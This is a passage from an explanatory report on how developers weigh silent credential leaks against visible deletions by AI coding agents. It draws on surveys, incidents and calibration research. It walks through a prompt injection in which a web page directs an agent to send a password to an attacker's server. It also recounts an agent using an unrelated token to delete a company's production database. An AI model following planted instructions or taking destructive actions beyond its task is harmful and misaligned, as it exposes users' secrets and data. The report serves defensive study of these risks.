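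The examples people answered questions about before setting the rules may have made a ban on private access look more sensible than a ban on deletion. One of the deletion examples involved obvious junk, and in both private access examples the assistant acted without being asked.

The actions in Yan's study are also milder than the failures that developers face. They involved an old timesheet rather than a production database, and an assistant reading its owner's messages rather than sending them to a stranger. One action did reveal something to outsiders, a public post saying that the user was travelling. Only seven of the 34 people who decided on every action approved it, the lowest figure for any action. This suggests that people can be quite protective when an exposure is easy to recognise, though the difference between seven approvals and 12 could be chance.

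Yan's participants and the players of the game differed too much for a direct comparison. Still, the results would be consistent if people object to exposure when they recognise it, but recognise it in a command less often than deletion. Reading also looks harmless to many developers. In the study by Salerno and colleagues, 98.1% of developers said they were readier to grant read-only requests than others. An experimenter could test this explanation by showing developers the same dangerous commands with and without a plain sentence about their effect. If developers simply care less about leaks than about deletion, the sentence should make little difference to how many leaks they approve.

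People who recognise an action may still not stick to what they said about it beforehand. At the start of the study, Yan asked participants which kinds of action the assistant should never take. In the group that set rules, the assistant later asked permission 56 times for an action that the same person had said it should never take, and participants approved 24 of those requests. Some may have reconsidered once they saw the particular case, but Yan's data cannot show how many.

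## What developers say they fear

Developers surveyed about coding agents describe leaks as very serious, and in some answers they rate leaks as worse than deletions. This is evidence against the simplest explanation for why developers neglect silent failures, which is that they think a stolen password matters little. Yet many also say they don't look closely before approving the kinds of action that can cause a leak.

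### Three surveys from 2026

In August and September 2026, Wu and colleagues ran the largest of three recent surveys. They recruited developers through LinkedIn, personal referrals and Prolific, a service that pays people to take part in research. They kept 203 of the 583 submissions and rejected 251 of the others because the respondents finished too quickly to have answered carefully. Half of the remaining developers used agents every day, and 79% used Claude Code. The survey asked how concerned they were about various risks and how often they approved each of seven types of agent action without close review.

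Salerno and colleagues built their survey from remarks that recurred in their 18 interviews. The 107 people who answered the permission questions ticked the statements that applied to them, including statements about which requests they were more likely to grant, less likely to grant or never willing to grant.

In *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026), Mittal, Neville and colleagues sorted complaints from Reddit into 23 kinds of failure. They recruited 73 people who use agents often, 45% of them in software engineering, and had each person assess five of these kinds. For each one, participants read a definition and a scenario of about 150 words, then said whether they had experienced that kind of failure. They also rated how serious it was and how easy it was to notice, on scales from 1 to 5.

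| | Wu and colleagues | Salerno and colleagues | Mittal and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 203 developers | 107 practitioners | 73 agent users, with 14 to 17 rating each kind of failure |
| Leaks | 68% very or extremely concerned about leaked secrets | 61.7% would never grant access to sensitive data | Exposure of information scored 4.14 out of 5 for severity |
| Deletions and dangerous commands | 62% very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands | 69.2% less likely to allow deletion; 23.4% would never allow it | No separate category |
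| Reported behaviour | 64% often approved at least one type of action without close review | 47.7% read requests carefully; 20.6% approve by default | People who had met a failure were less likely than others to propose tighter permissions |

### How leaks rank against deletions

The survey by Wu and colleagues found a six-point gap between worry about leaked secrets and worry about unsafe commands, which is small for a sample of 203. Some unsafe commands also leak data, so the two answers overlap. The safest reading is that developers worry about both to a similar degree.

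Salerno and colleagues found a much larger gap. Nearly 62% of their respondents would never give an agent sensitive data, and 56.1% would never give it root or sudo access, which means full control of the machine. Only 23.4% ruled out deletion altogether. Many practitioners seem willing to allow deletion after a check. One interviewee, whose agent had once asked to delete the whole C drive, said they ask why a deletion is needed and prefer to do it themselves. The interviewee also keeps backups and uses Git so they can recover from mistakes.

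But the wording of the options probably accounts for some of this gap. The phrase "sensitive data" implies that harm is possible, while "deletion" covers everything from a folder of build output to a customer database. If the survey had offered "delete data that has no backup", far more people might have ticked "never".

Participants in a study by Mittal and colleagues rated bypassing a security control (4.24) and exposing information (4.14) as the most severe agent failures. They gave low ratings to misstating which tools the agent has (1.83) and asking for permission it doesn't need (1.93). None of the study's 23 categories of failure covers only deletions. The category for consequential actions taken without permission includes both deleting files and publishing unreviewed code, so the study can't show whether people consider a leak worse than a deletion.

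The exposure category also covers more than stolen credentials. Participants saw one of three scenarios for it. In the one that Mittal and colleagues print, a person asks an AI tool to extract the text of a contract and finds a stranger's name, address and phone number in the result. A developer might rate the theft of a database password differently.

Participants generally rated the failures they thought hardest to notice as the most severe. Across the 23 kinds of failure, the rank correlation between ease of noticing and severity was −0.61, where −1 would mean the two rankings were exact opposites. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that people dismiss failures because they are silent.

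A failure isn't necessarily more frightening because it is silent. In the technology ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected, hazards with delayed or poorly known effects tended to seem less risky. The difference may come from which failures were on the list. Several of the most noticeable agent failures are trivial, such as an agent that apologises too much, while the hidden ones include security breaches. To test the effect of silence itself, a researcher would have to describe the same failure twice and vary only how soon the user finds out.

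These answers give little reason to think that developers rank severity wrongly, but they can't prove the ranking right, because the actual harm depends on which key leaks or which database is lost.

### Why "read-only" can mislead

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, about 105 of the 107 respondents (98.1%) were more willing to grant an agent read-only access than other kinds. About 66 said they would never grant access to sensitive data, so at least 64 must have given both answers (105 + 66 − 107 = 64).

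The two answers are consistent if the agent can read only files that contain nothing sensitive. That takes some work to arrange on a typical developer's machine, because credentials often sit in ordinary configuration files, and an agent that can read those files could leak the credentials.

1. The agent opens a configuration file to find out why a program can't connect to its database. The file contains the database password, which is now part of the text the model is working from.
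2. The agent reads a web page about the error. An attacker has hidden instructions in the page.
3. Following those instructions, the agent requests a second web page and puts the password in the address. The attacker's server records the address.

No file on the developer's machine has changed, and every step looks like reading. Read-only access limits what an agent can alter, so it protects well against deletions, but it does little to prevent leaks unless something also limits where the agent can connect. Even the first step sends the password to the company that runs the model, unless the model runs on the developer's own equipment. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues said they decide whether they are comfortable sharing a project's data before using an agent on it.

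The figures from Wu and colleagues suggest that developers watch the first step of a leak, reading the data, more closely than the last, sending it out. 21% of developers often approved reading secrets and other sensitive files without close review, the lowest share for any type of action. The highest was 36%, for access to the internet, external services and connected tools. Running destructive or privileged commands fell between the two.

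Some of this difference is justified. Most internet access is harmless, since agents routinely look up documentation, whereas a request to open a file of passwords is unusual and should attract attention. But Claude Code's Manual mode requires approval for everything except reading, so a developer who would refuse to let it open a credentials file may not be asked.

In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 76.6% of practitioners said they check requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges more carefully than others. This habit makes sense for most requests, since a wrong edit is much more common than a theft. Some respondents seem aware that it overlooks what the agent reads, because 45.8% wanted a clearer view of what the agent had accessed. One interviewee imagined a map of the computer's folders showing where the agent had gone and what it had read.

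In the study by Salerno and colleagues, package installation comes up only in the interviews, where people mentioned it as one of the requests that made them cautious. One said they would like to pay more attention to it. That is very little evidence about how seriously developers take poisoned dependencies.

### Concern and close review

In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 130 of the 203 developers (64%) often approved at least one of the seven types of action without close review. For each type, at least 21% of developers often did so. If these habits were independent, at least 81% of respondents would have had one or more of them (1 − 0.79⁷). The lower figure suggests that the habits cluster, with some developers approving many types of action without close review and others almost none. This looks more like a general way of working than a separate judgement about each type of action.

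Developers who say they review an agent's code carefully are not much more careful about approving its actions. Among those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code an agent wrote, 61% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 67% of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Developers who inspected diffs, which are line-by-line lists of changes to each file, were less likely to approve four types of action without close review, including reading secrets and running destructive commands. Wu and colleagues suggest that a diff gives people something concrete to check. That explains the result for edits better than for reading secrets, which leaves no diff. Developers who inspect diffs may just be more methodical.

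The researchers also compared how worried developers were with the precautions they took. None of the 80 comparisons between a concern and a safeguard was statistically significant, but 11 of the 72 between a concern and a privacy practice were. For example, worried developers were more likely to remove sensitive details from what they typed to the agent. They seem to take more care over what they give the agent, but not to restrict what it can find on its own.

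None of the eighty comparisons produced a significant result, but the survey could easily have missed a weak relationship. It had 203 respondents, and most were very concerned about most risks, which left few relaxed developers to compare them with. The survey does rule out a strong relationship. If fear of leaks were the main reason developers restrict access, the comparisons would probably have shown a link.

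Approving without close review is sometimes reasonable. A developer who has seen the same test command 200 times has little to gain from reading it again. Wu and colleagues treat the answers as reports of a habit, not as errors. They didn't ask about allow-rules, so someone who has allowed every Python command in advance could truthfully say that they review every request they receive.

Respondents mostly reported safeguards that act before harm occurs. Of the 203, 63% required approval or a warning before risky actions and 53% restricted the agent's access. Only 20% logged or audited the agent's actions, although a log may be the only way to discover a leak afterwards. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 57.9% said they wanted lasting records of agent activity. The samples differ, but the figures suggest that many developers want a log and do not have one.

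### People who know about incidents

Ignorance of past incidents does not seem to explain careless approval, since Wu and colleagues found that developers who knew of incidents were less careful than those who did not. Of the 147 respondents who knew of any security or privacy incident, or any worrying practice, that involved agents, 103 (70%) often approved some type of action without close review. Of the 46 who knew of none, 20 (43%) did.

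The odds of approving in this way were about three times as high for people who knew of an incident (103 to 44) as for those who did not (20 to 26). The published odds ratio is 3.02. Heavy users might both hear about more incidents and approve more requests, so the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for where they were recruited. The ratio fell only to 2.76, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.32 to 5.78, so the real difference could be modest or very large.

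Wu and colleagues asked all their questions at the same time, and point out that they can't tell whether the awareness or the approval habit came first. Their results therefore don't show that learning about incidents makes developers careless. The habit could plausibly have come first, because the question about incidents also covered practices that developers can come across in their own projects, such as generated code with passwords written into it. Developers who let agents act freely have more opportunities to see something worrying.

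The adjustment also leaves out differences that could matter. Two people who use agents daily for a year may receive very different numbers of prompts. Someone who works on a large commercial system probably gets more prompts and has more colleagues with stories to tell.

Differences in how developers describe themselves could produce the same pattern. A developer who follows security news may define "close review" strictly and admit to falling short of it, while one who has never heard of an attack on an agent may count a glance at a command as close review. The first developer could then appear less careful in the survey even if they were more careful in practice.

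Some of the difference may reflect a real effect, though. Developers who have read about several incidents but had none themselves may feel reassured, as people sometimes do after a near miss. One person interviewed by Salerno and colleagues had the opposite reaction, saying that "horror stories" about agents had made them more cautious. We can't tell from the survey result which reaction is more common, but it does show that knowing about incidents doesn't reliably go with careful approval.

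### Failures people have lived through

Only one of the 14 people who rated exposure of information for Mittal and colleagues said they had experienced it, the lowest share for any of the 23 kinds of problem. For agents that gave in to a user's mistaken opinion, 15 of 17 raters said they had encountered one. With only 14 raters, the true share of similar users who have experienced an exposure could be anywhere from under 1% to about a third.

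That share covers only exposures that somebody noticed. A participant whose agent had silently sent a key to a stranger would have answered "no" in good faith. Mittal and colleagues found that people reported more experience with the kinds of failure that were easier to notice, and they suggest that some failures may go unnoticed.

People who had experienced a kind of failure rated it as less severe than people who had not. On the five-point scale, their ratings were 0.60 points lower than those of people who had not experienced the failure but could imagine it, and 0.84 points lower than those of people who thought it would not happen in their work. People who had experienced the failure were also more willing to keep delegating similar tasks.

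Mittal and colleagues compare this to the description-experience gap, but the two groups rated different things. People with experience rated the most recent case they had encountered, while the others rated how serious such a failure would be if it happened to them. The scenarios were based on users' complaints on Reddit, and most real failures are probably milder than those. The experienced group could therefore have been accurately rating smaller problems.

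The ratings of noticeability have a similar weakness. People who had experienced failures rated them as easier to notice than people who had only imagined them did, but nobody can report a failure they missed. Suppose an agent exposes the data of 20 users and two of them notice. Those two may say the exposure was easy to spot, while the other 18 say it has never happened to them.

These effects could also explain part of the link between severity and silence. If few people have encountered a kind of failure, most of its ratings come from people imagining it, and imagined failures seem both worse and harder to spot. The effect is probably limited. The share of raters who had experienced a given failure ranged from 7% for exposure to 88% for giving in to a mistaken user. If experience changes a severity rating by 0.60 points, that difference would change the average severity by about half a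 point, while the averages for different kinds of failure were up to 2.4 points apart.

The researchers also tested memory by asking participants, before showing them any scenarios, to describe a time when something had gone wrong with an agent. Only 36 of the 73 described a specific failure relevant to the study, and their accounts covered 14 of its 23 kinds of failure. How often people recalled a kind of failure had almost no correlation (−0.06) with how many later said they had experienced it. For example, 13 of the 16 people who rated excessive flattery and apology said they had experienced it, but nobody had mentioned it earlier.

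With 36 accounts spread over 23 kinds of failure, chance would obscure any relationship. People asked for one example also tend to choose an interesting one, so they would be likely to pass over a fawning agent. Still, the result is a problem for anyone who estimates risk by recalling their own sessions, because the participants forgot, or didn't think to mention, failures that had happened in front of them.

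The remedies developers described also depended on their experience. Those who had only imagined a failure were more likely to propose changing the agent's permissions, while those who had experienced one leaned towards rewriting their instructions to the agent or checking its work by hand. These responses may be sensible when an agent has ignored a request or left a task unfinished, but they are a poor defence against leaks, because an agent under an attacker's influence may ignore its instructions and checking the finished code won't reveal that a password was stolen.

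### How far to trust the answers

How attentive people say they are depends heavily on the question. In the survey by Salerno and colleagues, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, but elsewhere in it 70.1% said they pay close attention to permissions. About a third said they skim requests, a fifth said they approve them by default, and a third admitted they had become less careful over time. The researchers suspect the last figure is too low. Anthropic's testers refused only 13.6% of planted dangerous commands, which suggests the higher estimates of attention are optimistic.

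Other answers are more consistent with usage records than they first appear. *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports a survey of about 1,100 developers and other professionals by Stack Overflow, the programmers' question-and-answer site. Sixty-three percent said they rarely or never let agents run entirely on their own, and 60% said they block agents from making system changes without approval. The first answer is compatible with Salerno and colleagues' finding that 40.2% of practitioners said they let the agent run with little active monitoring. It is also compatible with the popularity of allow-rules among Claude Code users, because a developer can sit at the screen while the agent runs commands that nobody approves individually.

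Stack Overflow also found that worry about security fell as use of agents increased. The share of respondents who strongly agreed that security was a barrier to using agents dropped from 56% in 2025 to 44% in April 2026, while the share using agents at work rose from 31% to 59%. This could be because developers grew used to the risk, because agents improved, or because the people who answered the smaller April survey differed from those who answered the annual one.

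For *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), Bappy, Hossain and colleagues interviewed 15 professional developers about security, then watched 14 of them complete programming tasks with Google's Gemini CLI. None of the 14 mentioned security in their first instruction to the agent, although several had described specific security weaknesses in the interview shortly before. Only two caught security flaws that the task had not pointed out.

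In one task, for example, developers asked for a feature that let users update their profiles. The agent wrote code that accepted any user number sent with the request, so anyone could have changed anyone else's profile. One developer spotted this at once. The other successful participant asked the agent afterward whether any security concerns remained, and it raised a type of attack the developer had not considered.

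The setting was artificial, and one participant said he would not have accepted the same result at work. A developer who leaves security out of the first instruction may also plan to deal with it during review, but the other 12 participants either didn't review the code for security or were satisfied with code that still had flaws. They had just talked about security, which should, if anything, have made them more alert to it than usual.

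Most of the study concerns generated code, which developers can inspect, rather than what an agent does on the machine, but two participants commented on permissions. One, a machine-learning engineer with four years of experience, realised during the session that the agent could run scripts on his computer and said that "it can do anything it wants". Another had taken away his agent's permission to write files after it repeatedly made changes he hadn't intended. He was responding to a failure he could see, and would have had no such prompt if the agent had quietly read too much.

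### Severity without likelihood

The premise that developers underweight silent failures is therefore still plausible, but only in a narrower form. Developers seem to know that a leak would be serious, but they may misjudge how likely one is or fail to act on what they believe. The surveys contain much less evidence about likelihood than about severity, because none of them asked for a probability.

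Asking developers how concerned they are about a leak can't separate how likely they think it is from how much damage they think it would do. One developer may be "very concerned" because a leak would ruin the company, even though they expect one only once in a million sessions. Another may give the same answer because they expect a minor leak every month. The first developer could still consider each individual approval safe.

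Mittal and colleagues came closest to measuring perceived likelihood, by asking participants whether a failure could happen in their own work. In 64 of the 365 assessments, the participant thought it would not. Both these participants and those who could imagine the failure happening rated it as more severe than people who had experienced it did. Evidently a person can regard a failure as very serious and still not expect it in their own work. A developer who thought about leaks this way would score high on concern and have no reason to read the next prompt. However, the 64 assessments cover all kinds of failure, and Mittal and colleagues do not report how many concerned leaks.

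There is better evidence that developers don't adjust their behaviour much to the stakes. Wu and colleagues asked how much autonomy respondents gave agents in 11 activities, from writing documentation to security and compliance work. Differences between developers explained about 28% of the variation in the answers, and differences between activities explained only 2%. Most of the rest could be measurement error or individual developers treating activities differently, so some developers may be selective. But respondents as a group gave agents only slightly less autonomy in security work than in other activities. Developers who granted more autonomy also reported more approval without close review and were no more likely to compensate with other safeguards.

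Developers' priorities explain part of this. When Wu and colleagues asked what would make developers give agents more autonomy, 66% of the 175 answers mentioned reliable work. About a third asked for limits on what the agent could do, another third for a clearer view of its actions, and 19% for ways to undo mistakes. One respondent was happy to let an agent act freely as long as it could not easily cause "a large, silent failure". A second question asked for the one thing that developers would fix or add. Reliability was named in 60% of the 97 answers, while limits fell to 11% and a clearer view to 13%. Some decline was inevitable because the question asked for only one thing. Developers face a similar choice at work, where restricting an agent takes time away from getting it to finish the job.

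## Which failures reach the public record

Developers who have never noticed a leak in their own work have to learn about leaks mostly from news stories and security bulletins. These don't make up for the limits of personal experience, because they don't cover deletions and leaks equally well. In the incidents that became public in 2026, people who lost data to an agent told the story themselves and named the agent, whereas credential thefts came to light when security firms examined poisoned packages, which doesn't reveal who had installed them.

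### The PocketOS database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage bookings, payments and vehicles. On 24 April 2026, its coding agent, Cursor running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the company's production database. The fullest account is *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, a statement that PocketOS's founder, Jer Crane, wrote a little over 30 hours after the deletion.

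1. The agent was doing a routine task in the staging environment, a copy of the system for testing, when it came across a credential that didn't match.
2. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a volume (a unit of storage) at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data.
3. To do so, it used an access token from a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to manage web addresses and didn't know that it could also delete data.
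4. Railway's system carried out the deletion without asking for confirmation. It took nine seconds.

Crane alerted Railway's chief executive publicly on X within ten minutes. Railway stored the volume's backups in the volume itself, so they seemed to be gone too, and the newest copy PocketOS could restore was three months old. On Saturday morning, people arrived at rental desks for their cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping the companies rebuild those records from payment records, calendars and emails.

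PocketOS got its data back three days after the deletion. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026) reproduces Crane's post of 27 April announcing the recovery. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, on Railway's blog, Mahmoud Abdelwahab explained that Railway also keeps "disaster backups" at another site, and that the agent's request had made the customer's ordinary backups look unavailable. Crane's statement was therefore honest about what PocketOS knew on Saturday, but it overstated the permanent loss.

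Crane's statement also gives only one side of a dispute. Crane says that Railway's tokens could not be limited to one environment, such as staging. Abdelwahab says they could, but that Railway's website didn't make it obvious which type to choose. The statement also isn't fully consistent, since Crane quotes the chief executive's public reply and later complains that there hasn't been one.

Later retellings added their own errors. Mallett (2026), in *An AI Agent Wiped a Company Database*, says that Anthropic operates Cursor, which was another company's product, and describes a 30-hour outage. According to Crane's statement, however, PocketOS had been waiting 30 hours for Railway to say whether it could recover the data, and customers were by then working from the old backup. In October, Prada (2026), in *Did AI Really Delete This Reality Show’s Entire Season*, recalled an agent "deleting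 the code that made the business run". Confusing the database with code matters to anyone learning from the case, because a developer can usually recover lost code from Git, but not a lost customer database.

### Two reports from the autumn

In September, a developer wrote on Reddit that Claude Code had deleted 48,218 files from a live project in 103 seconds. TechRadar's *Do not let programs run commands on your machine* reported the claim on 25 September, by which time the post had disappeared.

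According to SC Media UK's *AI coding agent deletes 48,000 files due to mishandled Windows junctions*, which draws on TechRadar's article, the agent was repairing software for analysing stock-options data and completed most of its tasks. While rebuilding a test environment, it encountered junctions, Windows links that look like folders but point to files stored elsewhere. The agent treated them as ordinary folders and deleted the live files they pointed to. It also damaged the project's Git repository so badly that the history was unrecoverable. Other Reddit users criticised the developer for keeping no remote backup. SC Media UK mentions no recovery of the files. The explanation is technically plausible, but the only source for the case is one person's deleted post.

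The October case probably didn't involve an agent. On 14 October, the Swedish newspaper Aftonbladet reported that an agent had deleted the finished second season of *The Challenge Sverige*, a reality show due to start on 22 November. *TV4 skjuter upp premiär* (Örn, 2026) summarised the report the same day. Aftonbladet's unnamed sources said that the production company had given an agent access to the server that held the edited episodes. The broadcaster, TV4, confirmed a "technical breakdown" but said it didn't know of any AI involvement.

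On 19 October, Priestley (2026) reported in *No, AI didn't delete a Swedish reality TV series* that TV4 had since investigated and found that human error caused the deletion, with no AI involved. TV4's programme director said that a backup had failed. The raw footage survived, so editors could re-edit the season, but the premiere moved to 2027.

The story about the agent persisted after TV4 denied it. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* kept the agent in its headline and put TV4's finding in the text. Prada mentions human error under the headline but still reports in the body of the article that an agent wiped the season.

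TV4 is not a neutral party, but its account, that someone at the company made the deletion and the backup failed, is unflattering to the broadcaster. Its investigation is better evidence than Aftonbladet's unnamed sources, so the case shouldn't count as a deletion by an agent. The public record of such deletions may contain other false cases, since people now readily believe that an agent is to blame.

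### When the backup fails too

In all three cases, the victim had no working backup at first. PocketOS's backups were in the same volume as the data, the September developer had no remote copy, and TV4's backup failed. These cases are a warning to anyone who assumes deletion is a recoverable failure. Git offers less protection than many developers may assume, because it normally keeps a project's history in a hidden folder inside the project. An agent that can delete the files can usually delete the history too, unless the developer has uploaded a copy elsewhere.

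But three cases from the news can't show how often deletions are permanent. A developer who restores a folder from Git in two minutes has no reason to tell anyone, and no journalist would write about it, so news stories overrepresent deletions where the backup failed. The first reports also tend to appear when things look worst. Anyone who read Crane's statement on Saturday and nothing after it would still believe that PocketOS had lost three months of bookings.

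Other Railway customers' experiences suggest that recovery also depends on the details of the deletion, and possibly on publicity. In *Postgress volume lost*, a thread on Railway's support forum, a customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, 11 days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through this type of request was immediate and permanent. PocketOS lost its volume through the same type of request, but Railway restored it from a disaster backup. Railway may have tried harder to recover PocketOS's volume because Crane's posts attracted attention, though the two cases may also have differed technically.

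After the PocketOS recovery, a children's science education business in Canada asked Railway for similar help in a thread titled *accidental DROP SCHEMA CASCADE on production Postgres, no dashboard backup*. The command had erased part of the database's contents without deleting the volume. Railway answered that these were "two very different scenarios", because its snapshot in the PocketOS case protected against the loss of a whole volume. Both losses may have been ordinary human mistakes. But a database owner would find it hard to appreciate beforehand the difference between losing a volume and losing the data in it.

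### Packages that steal credentials

Shai-Hulud is a family of worms, or self-copying malicious programs, that spread through npm packages and steal credentials. In October 2026, one version infected `tensorlake`, a package for building applications on the Tensorlake cloud service. The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026) describes how the worm worked.

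1. Someone added malicious files to the package's source code under the name of one of its maintainers, and the project's own release system published the new version.
2. When anyone installed that version, npm automatically ran a script that started the worm.
3. The worm collected npm and GitHub tokens, cloud credentials, cryptocurrency wallets and the settings of AI tools, including Claude and Cursor, and sent them to the attackers.
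4. If the victim published packages of their own, the worm released infected versions of those too.

Security firms found the infected package quickly. StepSecurity dated the first malicious change to 01:20 UTC on 7 October and the release to a day later. On 8 October, The Hacker News published findings from StepSecurity and another firm, Socket, and reported that npm no longer offered the infected version. The public therefore learned of the release about as quickly as it learned of PocketOS's deletion.

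An earlier wave was much larger. On 4 August, Underhill (2026) reported in *GitHub Account Breach Fuels Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* that a single compromised GitHub account had helped spread credential-stealing malware across hundreds of packages. The number of packages gives little idea of the number of victims, because one infected package may have a dozen users and another several million, and only those who installed the bad version while it was available were at risk.

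Poisoned packages are therefore fairly visible to security firms, but most victims see no sign of them. npm normally records the exact version of each package it installs, so developers can search their projects for `tensorlake` version 0.5.144, but they have no reason to look unless they follow security news. Removing the package may not stop the worm. According to StepSecurity, it writes settings files into other projects it can reach, so that it runs again when somebody opens one of those projects in Claude Code or the VS Code editor.

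The worm can also turn a silent failure into a visible one. It installs a monitor that keeps checking whether a stolen GitHub token still works. If the victim revokes the token, which is the usual response to a leak, the monitor runs more code from the attackers, probably to destroy data. The Hacker News reports that earlier versions of the worm did the same. A developer who sees files disappear might blame the agent that was running. The incident could then enter the public record as an accidental deletion, and nobody would learn of the theft.

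### What part agents played

AI tools appear in the reports on Shai-Hulud mainly as targets and as a means of restarting the worm. GitGuardian, a company that looks for exposed credentials, found in early August that one version searched 469 places on a victim's system, including the settings of AI tools. Earlier versions had searched 189, according to The Hacker News' *Shai-Hulud's Reach Just Grew to 469 Credential Locations. Here's What That Means* (2026). The attackers evidently expect developers to leave credentials in their AI tools' settings.

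This doesn't show that agents installed the infected packages. Some probably did, since agents routinely install packages, but there seems to be no public count. The worm's first script runs the same way whether a developer, an agent or an automatic build system requests the installation, and npm's record of the installed version doesn't show which one did.

If the agent's commands were logged, a victim could check the log for an installation at the right time. Even then, the infected package's name might not appear there. Most packages depend on others, which npm installs along with them, so an agent may request a harmless package and install an infected one with it. The developer who approved the request would have seen only the harmless package's name.

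To show that agents made matters worse, even a good count would have to be compared with agents' share of all installations. Suppose 1,000 people installed a poisoned version and an agent ran the command for 600 of them. If agents carry out 60% of all installations, their installations were no more likely to be poisoned than anyone else's. If agents carry out only 30%, theirs were 3.5 times as likely to be poisoned.

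- Agents: 600 poisoned installations ÷ 30% of all installations = 20 per percentage point
- Everyone else: 400 ÷ 70% = 5.7 per percentage point

Agents could still increase the total number of thefts by installing more packages, even if they are no worse at choosing them. They could also reduce the total by installing fewer unnecessary packages.

### What the counts leave out

The best-known incidents are too few to show how often each kind of failure happens, and the larger collections leave out many of the cases that matter here. In *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, the data-security company Cyera collected 188 cases in which AI agents caused damage "without any attackers involved". This definition excludes every theft through a poisoned package or a prompt injection. Cyera also sells products that protect data from agents, so it benefits if the number alarms readers. Its tally is evidence that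 accidents happen, but it can't be used to compare them with thefts.

Other collections include only incidents that somebody has already published. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harm from AI, lists the PocketOS deletion as incident 1469, but it cannot list a theft that nobody has noticed. The 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied were also public, and were about the misuse of files. Security firms count infected packages, whether or not they harmed anyone, so the hundreds infected in August cannot be meaningfully compared with Cyera's 188 damaging incidents.

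There seems to be no published count that compares deletions and leaks by coding agents. An invented example shows how misleading a count based on public reports could be. Suppose that agents cause 1,000 deletions and 1,000 thefts in a year. Victims notice 95% of the deletions but only 10% of the thefts. They trace 90% of the deletions they notice to the agent, but only 5% of the thefts, and they make 2% of the traced cases public. The public record would then contain about 17 deletions and probably no thefts.

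| | Deletions | Thefts |
|---|---|---|
| Happen | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Victim notices | 950 | 100 |
| Victim traces it to the agent | 855 | 5 |
| Victim makes it public | 17 | 0.1 |

If deletions and thefts were equally common, the public would hear of about 170 deletions for every theft. If thefts were 100 times as common, it would still hear of only ten thefts for every 17 deletions. The ratio in the news is therefore a poor guide to the true ratio without the percentages in between, which nobody knows for thefts. Laws that require companies to report stolen personal data would raise the last percentage for some thefts, but companies can't report thefts they haven't noticed.

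Thefts do get plenty of publicity, and a developer who follows the security press in 2026 may well have read more about Shai-Hulud than about PocketOS. But articles about thefts describe a compromised package and usually don't identify a particular developer who let it in. The PocketOS story has a founder, a nine-second deletion and a written "confession" from the agent. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Rogue AI tasked with renumbering pages accidentally deletes law professor's entire syllabus* even quotes the agent's apology for its "carelessness".

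Such apologies are weak evidence of what went wrong, because a language model can produce a plausible explanation for a mistake whether or not it is true. But they make a story memorable, so developers may find it easier to imagine their own agent deleting a database than their own approval letting in a worm, as the theory of availability would predict.

### Odds that change

Even an accurate record of the past year could be a poor guide to the next, because attackers keep changing their methods. The version of Shai-Hulud found in August searched more than twice as many places for credentials as earlier versions did, so an infection may now do more damage.

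Attacks may also become more common, which would make earlier sessions that passed without trouble weaker evidence of safety. In the earlier example, a developer who would notice 5% of leaks and had noticed none in 500 sessions could put the upper limit on the leak rate at 12% of sessions. If the chance of a leak had tripled after the first 450 sessions, each of those 450 would count only a third as much as evidence about the current rate.

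- Evidence about the current rate: 450 ÷ 3 + 50 = 200 sessions
- Upper limit on the current rate: 3/(200 × 0.05) = 30% per session

The tripling is hypothetical, and the 30% is again only an upper limit. But after such a change, the developer's record would rule out much less than before, and they would have seen no sign of this in their own sessions.

Within days of the PocketOS incident, Railway reduced the risk of permanent deletion by letting customers undo any deletion for 48 hours, including one requested by an agent. A PocketOS customer who remembers the April incident may now worry too much about losing a volume. A developer may also worry too little about theft after an uneventful summer.

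## Whether calibration training helps

Developers can't get reliable odds from their own sessions or the news, but they might learn to estimate odds better. Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. If a well-calibrated developer gives each of 100 tasks a 90% chance of success, about 90 will succeed. In calibration training, people make many such estimates and then find out how often they were right. This often makes them less overconfident on questions like the ones they practised on. Leaks are harder to practise on because they are rare and a trainer often can't tell whether one has happened.

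### Practice and feedback

In *Training for calibration*, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980) had people make 200 probability judgements in each of 11 sessions, with detailed feedback after every session. They improved considerably, but nearly all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions produced the same pattern.

Such rapid learning suggests that people picked up a simple correction. Someone who finds that they are right only 65% of the time when they say 80% can start saying 65%, without knowing any more about the subject. This correction works only where people make the same error again. After training, the participants did modestly better on several related tasks and no better on two others. About a third of them already used probabilities well on some tasks before training.

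Shorter training can also have some effect. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app*, Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice had 153 business students make 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than half an hour with the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence.

People may also become overconfident because they look for reasons for an answer they have already chosen. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, therefore had people list reasons for and against each possible answer before choosing one, with moderate success. A developer could similarly write down the ways a secret might leak before turning on bypass mode. This might help if developers neglect leaks because they are hard to imagine, but the experiment used ordinary two-choice questions.

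### Forecasting world events

The best evidence for training comes from a forecasting tournament that a US intelligence research agency began sponsoring in 2011. University teams competed to predict events such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before the end of the year. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) describes how the most successful team tested training on its own forecasters.

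The tournament used the Brier score, which is based on the squared difference between a forecast and what happened. For a question with two possible outcomes, it adds the squared errors for both, so it runs from 0 (certain and right) to 2 (certain and wrong). For someone who gives an event a 90% chance:

- The event happens: (0.9 − 1)² + (0.1 − 0)² = 0.02
- It does not happen: (0.9 − 0)² + (0.1 − 1)² = 1.62

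Forecasters can expect their best score if they state what they really believe.

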